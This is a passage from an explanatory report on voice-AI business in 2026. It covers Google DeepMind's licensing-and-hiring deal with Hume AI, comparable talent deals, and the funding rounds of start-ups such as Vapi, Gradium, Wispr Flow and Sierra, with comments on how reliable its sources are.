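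That division makes sense because most people speak faster than they type, but they read faster than they listen and can skim a page for the line they need. Talking to a computer is also awkward in a shared office. Speech therefore seems more likely to replace the keyboard than the screen.

ElevenLabs' business does not depend on Hulme being right, because phone calls, audiobooks and dubbed films already rely on speech, and companies can automate them even if people keep typing to chatbots. But Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which owns part of ElevenLabs, points out that no industry relies entirely on calls, since email, web chat and text messages matter too.

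### Hiring the team instead of funding it

On 22 January, the day LiveKit announced its round, Wired reported that Google DeepMind had signed a licensing agreement with Hume AI, a start-up that builds emotionally expressive voice software, and would hire its chief executive, Alan Cowen, and several of its top engineers. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* and eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) repeated Wired's account, so they add little independent confirmation, but nobody involved appears to have disputed it.

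In such a deal, the buyer hires people from the start-up and licenses its technology, while the start-up remains a separate company. Investors keep their shares, but the company loses its founder. Hume raised $50 million in early 2024, and how much of that its investors recover may depend largely on the undisclosed licence fee.

A later deal gives some idea of what the Hume deal cost. In May, DeepMind agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license technology from Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). That is less than $5 million per researcher, including the technology. Contextual does not specialise in voice, so Hume's price may have been quite different.

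Meta bought two voice start-ups outright in 2025, PlayAI, which makes synthetic voices, and WaveForms, which works on emotion in speech. Google's parent company, Alphabet, used two methods in the same week. DeepMind wanted Hume's skills for Google's own products, while GV's investment in Synthesia, made four days after the Hume report, bought a share of Synthesia's future profits. Deals like Hume's are mostly a threat to ElevenLabs, because they can strengthen a competitor at a fraction of the cost of a Series D and they tempt researchers to leave.

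### Funding after the first quarter

Keenable's *Voice AI fundraising snowballed* found 87 voice companies that had raised money in the three years to September 2026. Of their latest rounds, 50 came in 2026, 29 in 2025 and 7 in 2024. Counting only the latest rounds exaggerates the increase, because it leaves out companies' earlier rounds. ElevenLabs, for example, raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026 but appears only under 2026.

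Individual deals give a better picture. For the second quarter, NeuronFeed lists $50 million for Vapi, a platform for building phone agents, $85 million for Rylo and $30 million for Prosper AI. Coval's $28 million round, reported in June in *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents* (Dina, 2026), was also small by January's standards. NeuronFeed may have missed larger rounds, since its list has gaps and even gives the amount of ElevenLabs' Series D as undisclosed.

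In July Gradium's first round reached $100 million, with Nvidia among the new investors, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Joins $100 Million Bet on Gradium Voice AI* (2026). That total includes the $70 million from December, so only about $30 million was new. A month later Wispr Flow raised $280 million at a $2 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Wispr Flow Raises $280 Million and Debuts Voice AI Model* (2026). That would have been the third-largest of the six rounds in the table.

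Smaller companies still raised money in the autumn. Dina (2026), in *Modulate raises $25M to sell AI that listens to voice calls*, describes a Boston company that analyses call audio directly instead of transcripts. Tech.eu's *Deepslate secures €7.7M for its European voice AI platform* (2026), published three days later, describes a developer of direct speech models that runs them in European data centres.

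January seems to have had more large rounds than any later month, but the largest sums came at the end of the year. Sierra raised $1.75 billion in November, more than New Market Pitch's first-quarter total for 20 companies. That list counts Sierra as a conversational AI company, so the comparison uses the same definition.
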